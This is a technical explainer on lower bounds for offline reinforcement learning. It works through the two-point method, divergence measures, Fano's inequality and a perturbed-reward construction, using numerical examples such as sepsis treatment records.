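# Lower bounds on the error of offline reinforcement learning, proved with perturbed rewards

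## What is estimated from a fixed dataset, and what counts as an error?

Offline reinforcement learning is the task of learning to make a series of decisions well from a fixed record of earlier decisions and their results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, observes what follows and adjusts. In the offline version, other people have already chosen the actions, and the program can't test what a different choice would have led to. Part of the difficulty is finding good algorithms, but a dataset can also lack information that any algorithm would need. Statisticians measure the effect of this missing information by proving lower bounds, which are levels of error that no possible algorithm can get below.

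Medical records are a common example. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models*, divided the intensive-care records of about 12,600 patients with sepsis into four-hour windows. The state is the patient's measurements in a window. The action is the doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) given in that window, each at one of three levels, which makes nine possible actions. The reward is minus the patient's next score on a scale of organ failure, so a higher reward is better. The dataset contains about 215,000 transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Each patient contributes about 17 transitions on average, covering nearly three days of care.

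Nobody can try a new dosing rule on those patients, so the researchers trained a simulator of patients and compared rules by running them in it. Their rule scored −5.33, the doctors −5.59, and random treatment −8.27. But a simulator built from records is trained on little data wherever the doctors rarely did what the new rule recommends.

Treatment records can also be confounded, a problem that most of the theory assumes away. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that data collected under one rule is evidence about another rule only under causal assumptions. One of them is, roughly, that the recorded history covers whatever influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave more vasopressors to patients who looked worse in ways that nobody wrote down, the drug will look harmful in the data. The lower bounds discussed here apply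 even without confounding, so confounding is an additional difficulty.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as having $S$ states, $A$ actions, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state, a mean reward $r(s,a)$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient reached that state.

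The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. In the sepsis study, $\gamma$ was 0.7, so a reward two windows (eight hours) later counts for about half as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is a rough measure of how many steps ahead still matter. It is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. In some papers, there is no discount and the process stops after a fixed number of steps, the horizon $H$.

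A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, with $\pi(a\mid s)$ the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Its Q-function is the expected total of discounted rewards from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

In every such MDP at least one policy is best from all states at once. Its Q-function is the optimal Q-function, $Q^*$. Anyone who had $Q^*$ could act optimally without further planning, by taking the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. It is also the only function that satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

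$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state.

A small example from Chen, Chi and colleagues shows why $Q^*$ is hard to estimate. A state has one action and gives a reward of 1 at every step. The process stays there with probability $p$ and otherwise moves permanently to a state with zero reward. The Bellman equation becomes $Q^*=1+\gamma p\,Q^*$, so $Q^*=1/(1-\gamma p)$. With $\gamma$ and $p$ both at 0.99, $Q^*$ is about 50. If $p$ is 0.98 instead, $Q^*$ is about 34, so an error of one percentage point in a transition probability lowers the value by a third. An error in the reward has a smaller effect but is still amplified. Raising the reward from 1 to 1.01 per step raises $Q^*$ by about 0.5, fifty times the change in reward.

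Assumptions about what the learner knows in advance differ between papers. Chen, Chi and colleagues assume that the learner knows the rewards exactly and has to learn only the transitions. In *Instance-optimality in optimal value estimation*, Khamaru, Xia and colleagues (2021) let the learner see each reward with random noise added. The choice makes only a moderate difference to the algorithms, but a proof that works by changing the rewards slightly needs the noise, because a learner who saw the exact rewards would detect the change immediately.

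The last two definitions are both frequencies. The occupancy of a policy records how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

where the starting state comes from some distribution $\rho$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The value of a policy is its average reward under these frequencies, multiplied by the effective horizon:

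$$V^\pi(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The data distribution $\mu(s,a)$ is how often each pair $(s,a)$ appears in the dataset, as a fraction of all pairs. In the hospital, $\mu$ reflects what the doctors did, and $d^\pi$ reflects what a proposed rule would do. These distributions can differ greatly, and the size of the difference strongly affects the bounds.

### Three ways of getting the data

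Theorems that look alike often assume different kinds of data. The strongest assumption is a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state-action pair. Hospitals, for example, have no such simulator. Khamaru and colleagues assume $N$ independent samples of every pair, or $N\times S\times A$ transitions in all.

In a more realistic model, the dataset contains $n$ independent transitions. Each state-action pair is drawn from $\mu$, and the next state from $P$. The learner does not control $\mu$, so some pairs may appear thousands of times and others never. Chen, Chi and colleagues use this model for most of their treatment of offline learning.

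Real logs usually consist of trajectories, in which each transition starts where the last one ended, so the 17 or so windows of one patient's stay are far from independent. Authors often ignore this dependence in their analysis. Chen, Jiao and colleagues describe their data as a running log but assume independent draws, noting that others have handled dependent data under extra conditions. Chen, Chi and colleagues remark that results for independent transitions often extend to a single long trajectory.

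That seems fair when there are few enough states for each to recur many times, but it is less safe when the number of states is vast. Independent draws will then almost never include the same state twice, whereas a trajectory always shows what happened after the state it just reached. A lower bound that relies on isolated transitions being uninformative could fail for trajectories.

Khamaru and colleagues proved the sharpest theorem about errors in estimating $Q^*$, but it is for the generative model. In offline terms, this is a dataset with exactly the same number of samples for every state-action pair, so $\mu(s,a)=1/(SA)$. Applying the theorem to hospital records requires working out how it changes when $\mu$ is not uniform.

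### Three kinds of error

Suppose an algorithm computes an estimate $\hat Q$ from the dataset, then derives a policy $\hat\pi$ that takes the action with the highest $\hat Q$ in each state. There are at least three sensible ways to score the result.

| Error | Formula | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in $Q^*$ | $\max_{s,a}\lvert\hat Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)\rvert$ | One bad estimate anywhere |
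| Average squared error in $Q^*$ | $\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\big(\hat Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)\big)^2$ | Bad estimates on pairs with a lot of weight |
| Policy loss | $V^*(\rho)-V^{\hat\pi}(\rho)$ | Bad decisions in states that the learned policy reaches |

Khamaru and colleagues use the largest error. Chen, Jiao and colleagues use the square root of the average squared error, and they allow the average to be weighted by a distribution other than $\mu$. A patient would care about policy loss, which is how far the learned policy's value falls below $V^*$, the value of the optimal policy.

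The largest error, the average squared error and the policy loss can differ widely for the same estimate. If an estimate is exact on 999 of 1,000 equally weighted pairs and off by 10 on the other, the largest error is 10, but the average squared error is only 0.1, with a square root of about 0.3. The policy loss depends on where the error is. It is zero if $\hat Q$ makes a poor action look even poorer, but may be serious if $\hat Q$ makes a dangerous action look like the best one in a common state. Adding 5 to every value of $Q^*$ gives a largest error of 5 and an average squared error of 25, but the policy loss is zero because the ranking of the actions is unchanged.

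What a theorem implies depends on which error it bounds. The root-mean-square error never exceeds the largest error, so a lower bound on the root-mean-square error is also a lower bound on the largest error, but the converse does not hold. A lower bound on either error in $Q^*$ does not by itself imply a lower bound on the policy loss.

### What a lower bound claims

An upper bound concerns one algorithm. It is a guarantee that, on every instance in some class, the algorithm's error stays below a stated level. (An instance is one fully specified MDP together with the distribution that generates the dataset.) A lower bound concerns all algorithms: whichever one you pick, some instance in the class gives it at least the stated error. The best guarantee that any algorithm can offer over the whole class is the global minimax risk,

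$$\inf_{\text{algorithms}}\ \sup_{\text{instances}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\text{error}],$$

and upper and lower bounds close in on this number from opposite sides.

Chen, Chi and colleagues give a typical lower bound for the generative model. Suppose the number of samples per pair is at most

$$N\le \frac{c\,\log(SA)}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

for a certain small constant $c$. Then for any estimator of $Q^*$ there is an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions on which the largest error exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 1/4. They prove a companion statement for learned policies. As for the other side, an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and then solves the estimated MDP, needs no more data than this to find a near-optimal policy, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times the data, and moving from $\gamma=0.9$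 to $\gamma=0.99$ takes about a thousand times as much.

Because "for every algorithm" comes before "some instance", the hard instance can change with the algorithm. The theorem does not imply that a particular hospital's problem is among the hard ones. Some proofs do not identify the hard instance. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) works with averages over families of MDPs, which is enough because an algorithm whose average error over a family is at least $\varepsilon$ must have an error of at least $\varepsilon$ on some member.

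A lower bound also depends on assumptions about the data. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) mentions the extreme case where the data-generating process reveals $Q^*$ in one step, so a single sample would be enough for zero loss.

This is different from showing that one algorithm does badly. Chen, Chi and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions, whose mean rewards are 1 and 0. The log holds $N-1$ noisy rewards for the good action and only one for the bad action, with noise of standard deviation 1. The obvious algorithm, choosing the action with the higher average, has an expected loss of at least 0.075 however large $N$ becomes. This is because the bad action still has only one noisy reward, which exceeds the good action's average about one time in six when $N$ is large.

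This failure is a defect of the algorithm, not a limit on what the data can teach. We can instead subtract from each average a penalty that shrinks as the number of observations grows, and choose the action with the higher result. At 95% confidence, the proposed penalty is about 3.2 for an action seen once and about 0.1 for one seen a thousand times. The algorithm now chooses the bad action only if its single reward is about four standard deviations above its mean. This nearly eliminates the loss on the same dataset, so no lower bound could be as high as the first algorithm's loss.

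Global minimax risk depends only on the worst instance in the class. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) argues that such bounds therefore cannot show which decision processes, or which ways of collecting data, are easier than others. A lower bound for the instance at hand would be more informative, but no positive bound can hold for a single instance considered alone, because an algorithm that ignores the data and always outputs that instance's $Q^*$ has zero error on it.

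Khamaru and colleagues get round this with a local minimax risk. For an instance $M$ it is

$$\sup_{M'}\ \inf_{\hat Q}\ \max_{K\in\{M,M'\}}\ \sqrt{N}\;\mathbb{E}_K\big[\max_{s,a}\lvert\hat Q(s,a)-Q^*_K(s,a)\rvert\big].$$

The algorithm has to do well on both $M$ and one alternative $M'$, and the definition uses the alternative that makes this hardest. Printing a memorised answer no longer works, since it would be wrong on one of the two. The definition includes the factor $\sqrt N$ because errors of this kind typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. $\hat Q$ is chosen after $M'$, which favours the algorithm because its designer may know everything about both candidates except which one produced the data.

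## How can anyone prove that no algorithm does better?

Every algorithm's output depends on the true decision problem only through the dataset, and the proofs use this fact to cover all algorithms at once. Suppose that two problems could easily have produced the same dataset, but their correct answers are far apart. An algorithm that receives this dataset gives the same estimate in both cases, so the estimate must be far from at least one of the answers. This argument is called the two-point method and goes back to the statistician Lucien Le Cam.

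A small decision problem illustrates the method. It has one state, two actions that both lead back to that state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9. The dataset has 1,000 records, of which 100 are for action 1. Each recorded reward is the action's mean reward plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Action 1 has a mean reward of 0.5 in instance $M_0$ and 0.6 in $M_1$, while action 2 has a mean reward of 0.2 in both. The learner is given action 2's mean reward but not which instance produced the data.

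Action 1 is better in both instances, so the only difficulty is estimating the values. Taking action 1 forever is worth $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$ in $M_0$ and 6 in $M_1$. Taking action 2 once and then acting optimally is worth $0.2+0.9\times5=4.7$ in $M_0$ and $0.2+0.9\times6=5.6$ in $M_1$. The two Q-functions differ by 1.0 for action 1 and by 0.9 for action 2. The distance $D$ between them is the larger difference, 1.0.

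### The two-point bound

Let $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ be the probability densities of the whole dataset $x$ under $M_0$ and $M_1$. For any estimator $\hat Q$, let $e_0(x)$ be its largest error on dataset $x$ if $M_0$ is the truth, and $e_1(x)$ its largest error if $M_1$ is the truth. By the triangle inequality,

$$e_0(x)+e_1(x)\ \ge\ D\qquad\text{for every dataset }x.$$

In the example, an estimate of 5.3 for action 1 is off by 0.3 if the true value is 5 and by 0.7 if it is 6. Moving the estimate closer to one value moves it away from the other.

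The larger of the two expected errors is at least their average:

$$\max\big\{\mathbb E_0[e_0],\,\mathbb E_1[e_1]\big\}\ \ge\ \frac12\int\big(p_0(x)\,e_0(x)+p_1(x)\,e_1(x)\big)\,dx.$$

Replacing both densities by the smaller of the two can only reduce the right-hand side. The errors then have a common factor, and the triangle inequality applies:

$$\frac12\int\min(p_0,p_1)\,(e_0+e_1)\,dx\ \ge\ \frac D2\int\min(p_0,p_1)\,dx.$$

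The last integral is the overlap of the two densities. The usual way to express it is through the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\frac12\int\lvert p_0(x)-p_1(x)\rvert\,dx,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same dataset. Since $\lvert p_0-p_1\rvert=p_0+p_1-2\min(p_0,p_1)$ and each density integrates to 1, the overlap equals $1-\mathrm{TV}$. This completes the proof:

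$$\max\big\{\mathbb E_0[e_0],\,\mathbb E_1[e_1]\big\}\ \ge\ \frac{D\,(1-\mathrm{TV})}{2}.$$

The proof does not restrict $\hat Q$, so it covers a deep network, a program with unlimited computing time, and a randomized algorithm (for which one first averages over the coin flips). It also works for other measures of error. For the root-mean-square error with fixed weights, the same argument holds with $D$ measured in the same way. For the average squared error, the triangle inequality gives $e_0^2+e_1^2\ge D^2/2$, so the bound becomes $D^2(1-\mathrm{TV})/4$.

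In the one-state example, the 900 records of action 2 have the same distribution under both instances, so they don't help tell the instances apart. With Gaussian noise, the average reward of the other 100 records contains all their relevant information. That average has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is centred on 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the instance. Two bell curves centred one standard deviation apart have a total variation distance of 0.383. The error floor is therefore $1.0\times(1-0.383)/2=0.31$, so every algorithm has an expected error of at least 0.31 on one of the two instances.

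The bound is exact for this pair. Suppose an algorithm outputs the Q-function of $M_1$ if the average reward is above 0.55, and that of $M_0$ otherwise. Under either instance, it picks the wrong Q-function 31% of the time. Its error is 1.0 when it does, so its expected error is 0.31. More generally, the two error probabilities of the best possible test add up to exactly $1-\mathrm{TV}$. *About the lower bounds for the multiple testing problem* (2018) credits the testing inequality to a 1973 paper by Le Cam and notes that it is an equality.

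### Why proofs use other distances

Total variation was easy to calculate here because the 100 rewards reduce to one average. In a problem with many states and random transitions, it is an integral over all possible datasets. There is also no formula that gives the total variation for $n$ records from the total variation for one. In general, it grows at most $n$-fold, but this bound is often useless. For a single reward from action 1, the total variation between the two instances is 0.04, so the bound for 100 rewards is 4, although total variation can never exceed 1.

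Two other measures behave better. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is the expected log-likelihood ratio,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

It measures how strongly, on average, data from $P$ favour $P$ over $Q$. The Hellinger distance $H$ is defined by

$$H^2(P,Q)=1-\int\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx,$$

and lies between 0 and 1, like total variation. Conventions for it differ. *Statistical Guarantees for Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning* (2026) uses the definition above, whereas the squared distance in Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, is twice as large, so constants from different papers may not be comparable.

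Both measures have exact rules for independent records. The likelihood of $n$ independent records is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and KL divergences add up. The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, so the integral in the Hellinger distance multiplies:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^n,Q^n)=n\,\mathrm{KL}(P,Q),\qquad 1-H^2(P^n,Q^n)=\big(1-H^2(P,Q)\big)^n.$$

The second rule implies that $H^2(P^n,Q^n)\le n\,H^2(P,Q)$. An analysis of one record is therefore enough to bound the distance between whole datasets.

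To use these measures in the two-point bound, one needs inequalities that turn them into upper bounds on total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{H^2(2-H^2)}\le\sqrt2\,H,\qquad \mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

The inequality on the right is Pinsker's. Replacing TV with an upper bound still gives a valid lower bound on the error, but a weaker one than the exact TV would give.

For two Gaussian distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the KL divergence is $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and the squared Hellinger distance $H^2$ is $1-e^{-\Delta^2/(8\sigma^2)}$. In the example, each record of action 1 adds $0.1^2/2=0.005$ to the KL divergence, so 100 records add 0.5, and Pinsker's inequality gives $\mathrm{TV}\le0.5$. Between the datasets, $H^2$ is $1-e^{-0.125}\approx0.118$, which gives $\mathrm{TV}\le0.470$.

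| Method | Rule for $n$ independent records | Value or bound for TV | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total variation | No general rule | 0.383 | 0.31 |
| Hellinger distance | $1-H^2$ multiplies | 0.470 | 0.26 |
| KL with Pinsker's inequality | KL adds up | 0.500 | 0.25 |

The two shortcuts lower the floor by less than a fifth here, but the loss grows as the instances become easier to tell apart. With 400 records of action 1 instead of 100, the exact floor would be 0.16. The Hellinger distance would give 0.10, but the KL divergence would be 2, so Pinsker's inequality would only bound the total variation by 1, which gives a floor of zero.

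The KL divergence can also be infinite if $P$ can produce an outcome that $Q$ cannot. For example, the learner might see rewards without noise that are exactly 0.5 in one instance and 0.6 in the other. Total variation is then 1, so the floor really is zero. But if the outcome that is impossible under $Q$ is very rare under $P$, the KL divergence is infinite even though the datasets are hard to tell apart. The Hellinger distance remains useful in that case.

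### Global and local risk

Any two instances in a class give a lower bound on the class's global minimax risk, because an algorithm's worst-case risk over two instances can't exceed its worst-case risk over the whole class. The aim is to find the pair in the class that gives the highest bound.

The local minimax risk keeps one of the two instances fixed. The idea of measuring difficulty against a hardest nearby alternative goes back to Charles Stein in 1956, but the form used for Q-functions comes from a different problem. Cai and Low (2015), in *A Framework For Estimation of Convex Functions*, wanted to estimate the height $f(0)$ of an unknown convex curve $f$ from noisy observations. They defined the difficulty of a particular curve as

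$$R_n(f)=\sup_{g}\ \inf_{\hat T}\ \max\big\{R(\hat T,f),\,R(\hat T,g)\big\},$$

where $R(\hat T,f)$ is the mean squared error of the estimator $\hat T$ when $f$ is the truth, $g$ ranges over all convex curves, and $n$ sets the amount of data.

This measure separates easy curves from hard ones. For a straight line, $R_n(f)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For the V-shaped curve $\lvert t\rvert$ it shrinks only as $n^{-2/3}$, and for the parabola $t^2$ as $n^{-4/5}$. With a million observations, and ignoring constants, the V-shaped curve is a hundred times as hard as the straight line. (Observations far from zero help to locate the height of a line at zero, but they say much less about the tip of a V.)

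A real estimator does not know the two candidates in advance, so such a benchmark could be far below any achievable risk. Cai and Low constructed a single estimator whose risk is within a constant factor of $R_n(f)$ for every convex $f$. They also proved that if an estimator's risk at one curve is only a fraction $c$ of the benchmark, then its risk at some other curve is at least a constant times $\ln(1/c)$ times the benchmark there. These results depend on convexity, and Cai and Low explain that their framework fails for general curves. Anyone who uses the same definition for decision problems has to prove again that algorithms can reach the benchmark.

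To find the local risk in the one-state example, we hold the reward for action 1 at 0.5 in $M_0$ and vary it in $M_1$. If the reward in $M_1$ is 0.52, the datasets are nearly indistinguishable but the Q-functions differ by only 0.2, so the floor is 0.09. If it is 0.80, the Q-functions differ by 3, but it is usually clear from the data which model generated them, and the floor is 0.20. The floor is highest, at 0.34, when the reward in $M_1$ is about 0.65. *Geometry, Computation, and Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (2019) gives the general method of choosing the largest separation at which every test still has some fixed probability of error.

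For comparison, a learner who knows nothing about the candidates can average the 100 rewards and multiply by ten, which gives an expected error of about 0.80 for action 1. The two-point floor is lower by a factor of about 2.4, partly because it holds even for a learner who knows that only two answers are possible. Factors of this size are normal for the method, and most theorems proved with it leave the constant unspecified.

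### A lemma for Q-functions

Khamaru, Pananjady and colleagues (2020), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning Optimal?*, turned the two-point bound into a general tool for decision problems. They studied policy evaluation, the task of estimating the value of one fixed policy. The 2021 paper by Khamaru and colleagues on optimal values proves the same lemma for $Q^*$. For the generative model with $N$ samples of every state-action pair, and with the local risk scaled by $\sqrt N$ as before, the bound is

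$$\text{local risk at }M\ \ge\ \frac18\,\sup_{M'}\Big\{\sqrt N\,\max_{s,a}\lvert Q^*_M(s,a)-Q^*_{M'}(s,a)\rvert\ :\ H(M,M')\le\frac{1}{2\sqrt N}\Big\}.$$

Here $H(M,M')$ is the Hellinger distance between the distributions of a single observation under $M$ and $M'$, where one observation contains one sample of every pair. The alternatives $M'$ may differ from $M$ in the rewards alone or in the transitions alone. The lemma removes the algorithm from the problem, leaving only the search for an instance that produces almost the same data as $M$ but has a very different $Q^*$.

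If $H(M,M')\le1/(2\sqrt N)$, the squared Hellinger distance between the full datasets is at most $N\times1/(4N)=1/4$, so the distance is at most $1/2$. The total variation distance is then at most $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$. The two-point bound gives an error of at least $D(1-\sqrt2/2)/2\approx0.146\,D$, which is more than $D/8$.

The printed proofs in both papers differ from this one and contain a mistake. They bound total variation by $\sqrt2\,H^2$, but the correct bound is $\sqrt2\,H$. In the one-state example, $\sqrt2\,H^2$ is 0.17 and total variation is 0.38, so the printed bound fails. The papers also use Markov's inequality to get from expected errors to error probabilities, which loses a factor of two. With the mistake corrected, their argument would give only about $D/14$. The lemma is still true because the direct proof above does not need Markov's inequality.

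In the one-state example with $N=100$, the lemma allows a Hellinger distance of up to 0.05 per record. The mean reward of action 1 can then move by 0.14, which moves $Q^*$ by 1.4. The lemma's floor is one eighth of that, 0.18, which is about half of the best two-point floor, 0.34. But the lemma works for any number of states, even when nobody could calculate the exact total variation.

Considering only one alternative also misses part of the difficulty when the learner has to estimate many values at once. The 2020 paper by Khamaru and colleagues compares the two-point approach with an older definition of local risk, due to Jaroslav Hájek and Le Cam. That definition takes the worst case over all instances within a small distance of the given one, and lets the distance shrink as the sample grows. In the limit, the older risk can be up to about $\sqrt{2\log S}$ times the two-point quantity for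 $S$ states, or 3.7 times for 1,000 states. The older risk is larger because the largest of many random errors is usually larger than any particular one.

### From two instances to many

Fano's inequality, from information theory, handles many alternatives at once. Take $K$ instances whose Q-functions are all at least $D$ apart, and suppose that chance selects one of them, each with probability $1/K$, to generate the dataset. Whatever rule someone uses to guess the instance from the data,

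$$\Pr(\text{wrong guess})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{I+\log2}{\log K}.$$

The term $\log K$ is the uncertainty before anyone sees the data. The mutual information $I$ is how much the data reduce that uncertainty on average. If the data remove only a small part of the uncertainty, most guesses must be wrong.

Two more steps turn this into a bound on estimation. An estimate with an error below $D/2$ is closer to the true Q-function than to any of the others, so it identifies the instance. A wrong guess therefore implies an error of at least $D/2$. And, as Scarlett and Cevher show, the mutual information is at most the largest KL divergence between any two of the datasets, which for $n$ independent records is $n$ times the largest divergence for one record. Some instance must therefore have an expected error of at least

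$$\frac D2\left(1-\frac{n\,\mathrm{KL}_{\max}+\log2}{\log K}\right).$$

For $K=2$ this bound is never positive, because $\log2/\log2=1$. Scarlett and Cevher recommend a sharper form of Fano's inequality for that case, though the two-point method is simpler. Fano's inequality is more useful when $K$ is large. Pinsker's inequality gives no bound once the KL divergence between two datasets reaches 2, but Fano's inequality still gives one when the divergence grows in proportion to $\log K$. The instances can then be further apart, which raises the lower bound on the error.

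Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, used this to prove a lower bound on policy loss. Their decision problem has $S$ equally common states, and the action has no effect on which state comes next. Action 1 pays 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Action 2 pays 1 with probability $1/2+\delta$ in some states and $1/2-\delta$ in others, and the learner has to work out which states are which. Only a fraction $1/C^*$ of the records show action 2, where $C^*$ is at least 2. (It is the single-policy concentrability, the largest ratio of the optimal policy's occupancy to the data frequency.)

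Each pattern of plus and minus signs is an instance. The proof selects at least $e^{S/8}$ patterns, any two of which differ in at least a quarter of the states. In a state where two patterns differ, the better action in one instance is the worse action in the other, so either choice loses $\delta$ in one of them. The losses of any policy on the two instances therefore add up to at least $\delta/4$. This inequality replaces the triangle inequality, so the method can handle policy loss as well as errors in $Q^*$.

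The KL divergence between two instances is at most $16\delta^2/C^*$ per record. Rashidinejad and colleagues set $\delta=\sqrt{SC^*/(200N)}$, where $N$ is the total number of records and is large enough to keep $\delta$ below 1/3. With 100 states, the bracket in Fano's bound is then at least 0.30, and the lower bound on policy loss is of order $\sqrt{SC^*/N}$. A two-point proof could compare one pattern with its opposite, but $\delta$ would have to shrink to about $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ to keep the two datasets hard to distinguish. The resulting lower bound is smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt S$, or about ten for 100 states, because comparing only two patterns does not account for the learner having to work out the sign separately in every state.

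A third method, named after Patrice Assouad, makes a two-point comparison for each sign and adds up the results. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) derives all three methods from a single framework, which also covers data that an algorithm collects through its own choices. Anyone using these methods must still choose which instances to compare. Scarlett and Cevher describe that choice as "somewhat of an art", because the instances must be close enough to confuse any learner but far enough apart that confusing them causes a significant error.

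## How is the perturbed reward function built?

Applying the two-point lemma requires a suitable alternative instance. Khamaru and colleagues (2021) construct two, one by changing only the rewards and one by changing only the transitions. The reward construction is short enough to follow in full.

A problem with two states, A and B, is enough to check every step. Each state has one action, which leads to the other state. The mean reward is 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The data contain $N=1{,}000$ records for each state. Each recorded reward is the mean reward plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_r=1$. The Bellman equation gives $Q^*=4.05$ for A and 3.95 for B.

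### How one reward affects the values

Let $z$ stand for a state-action pair, and let $\pi$ be an optimal policy. The matrix $P^\pi$ contains the probabilities $P^\pi(z,z')$ that pair $z'$ comes directly after pair $z$ when $\pi$ chooses the next action. Its $k$-th power gives the probabilities for $k$ steps ahead. Adding up these powers, with the usual discount, gives the matrix

$$U=(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k (P^\pi)^k.$$

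The entry $U(z,z')$ is the expected number of visits to $z'$ by a process that starts at $z$ and then follows $\pi$, where a visit after $k$ steps counts as $\gamma^k$. Every row of $U$ sums to the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying row $z$ by $1-\gamma$ gives the occupancy of $\pi$ for a process that starts at $z$.

The value of a pair is the sum of all mean rewards, each multiplied by the discounted number of visits:

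$$Q^*(z)=\sum_{z'}U(z,z')\,r(z').$$

In the two-state cycle, a process that starts in A returns to A every two steps, so the discounted number of visits to A is $1+0.9^2+0.9^4+\dots=1/0.19=5.263$. For B it is $0.9/0.19=4.737$, and the two add up to $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The value of A is $5.263\times0.5+4.737\times0.3=4.05$, which agrees with the Bellman equation. If the reward in A were 0.01 higher, the value of A would rise by about 0.053.

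### The reward noise variance

Suppose that someone knows the transitions and the optimal policy, and estimates each mean reward by averaging its $N$ records. The error in the estimate of $Q^*(z)$ is then the sum of the errors in the averages, each multiplied by an entry of $U$. The errors in the averages are independent and each has variance $\sigma_r^2/N$, so the error in $Q^*(z)$ has variance $\sigma^2(z)/N$, where

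$$\sigma^2(z)=\sigma_r^2\sum_{z'}U(z,z')^2.$$

This is the reward noise variance. Let $z_0$ be the pair with the largest variance. (If several policies are optimal, the proof uses the one with the largest maximum variance.) In the cycle, $\sigma(z)=\sqrt{5.263^2+4.737^2}=7.08$ for both states, so either can serve as $z_0$, and we take A. With 1,000 records per state, the estimate of $Q^*(A)$ has a standard error of $7.08/\sqrt{1000}=0.22$.

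Since every row of $U$ has the same sum, $\sigma(z)$ depends on how evenly the visits are spread. A state that always returns to itself has all its visits in one place, so an error in its average reward is multiplied by ten and $\sigma$ is 10. When the visits are spread over many pairs, their independent errors partly cancel. A cycle of ten states has $\sigma=3.3$. With 1,000 states and each next state chosen uniformly at random, $\sigma$ is only 1.05. In general, $\sigma(z)$ lies between $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_r/(1-\gamma)$. Two problems with the same discount factor, noise and number of records per pair can therefore differ almost tenfold in how precisely anyone can estimate their values.

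### The perturbation

The alternative instance $M'$ has the same transitions as $M$, but its mean rewards are

$$r'(z)=r(z)+\frac{U(z_0,z)\,\sigma_r^2}{\sigma(z_0)\sqrt{2N}}.$$

The rewards rise most for the pairs that the process visits most often after starting at $z_0$. Pairs that it never reaches keep their old rewards. In the cycle, the reward rises by 0.0166 in A and by 0.0150 in B. These changes are small compared with the noise, since even the average of 1,000 recorded rewards has a standard error of 0.032, about twice either change. No reward in any problem rises by more than $\sigma_r/\sqrt{2N}$, which is 0.022 here.

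The next step is to measure how different the data look. One sample, in the sense of the lemma, contains one record of every pair. The transitions are the same in both instances, so they add nothing to the KL divergence. The rewards are independent Gaussian variables, and each pair adds the square of its change divided by $2\sigma_r^2$:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{2\sigma_r^2}\sum_z\big(r'(z)-r(z)\big)^2=\frac{1}{4N}\cdot\frac{\sigma_r^2\sum_z U(z_0,z)^2}{\sigma^2(z_0)}=\frac{1}{4N}.$$

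The last fraction equals 1 by the definition of $\sigma^2(z_0)$. For the cycle, the formula gives $(0.0166^2+0.0150^2)/2=0.00025$, or 1/4,000. The divergence over all $N$ samples is 1/4 for any $N$. The squared Hellinger distance never exceeds the KL divergence, so the Hellinger distance for one sample is at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$, which is the limit set by the lemma.

It remains to find how far the values move. If $\pi$ is still optimal in $M'$, the value of $z_0$ rises by

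$$\sum_z U(z_0,z)\big(r'(z)-r(z)\big)=\frac{\sigma_r^2\sum_z U(z_0,z)^2}{\sigma(z_0)\sqrt{2N}}=\frac{\sigma(z_0)}{\sqrt{2N}}.$$

In the cycle, this is $7.08/44.7=0.158$, so $Q^*(A)$ rises from 4.05 to 4.21. The rise is always about 0.71 of the standard error calculated above, so even someone who knew the transitions and the policy would have trouble detecting it.

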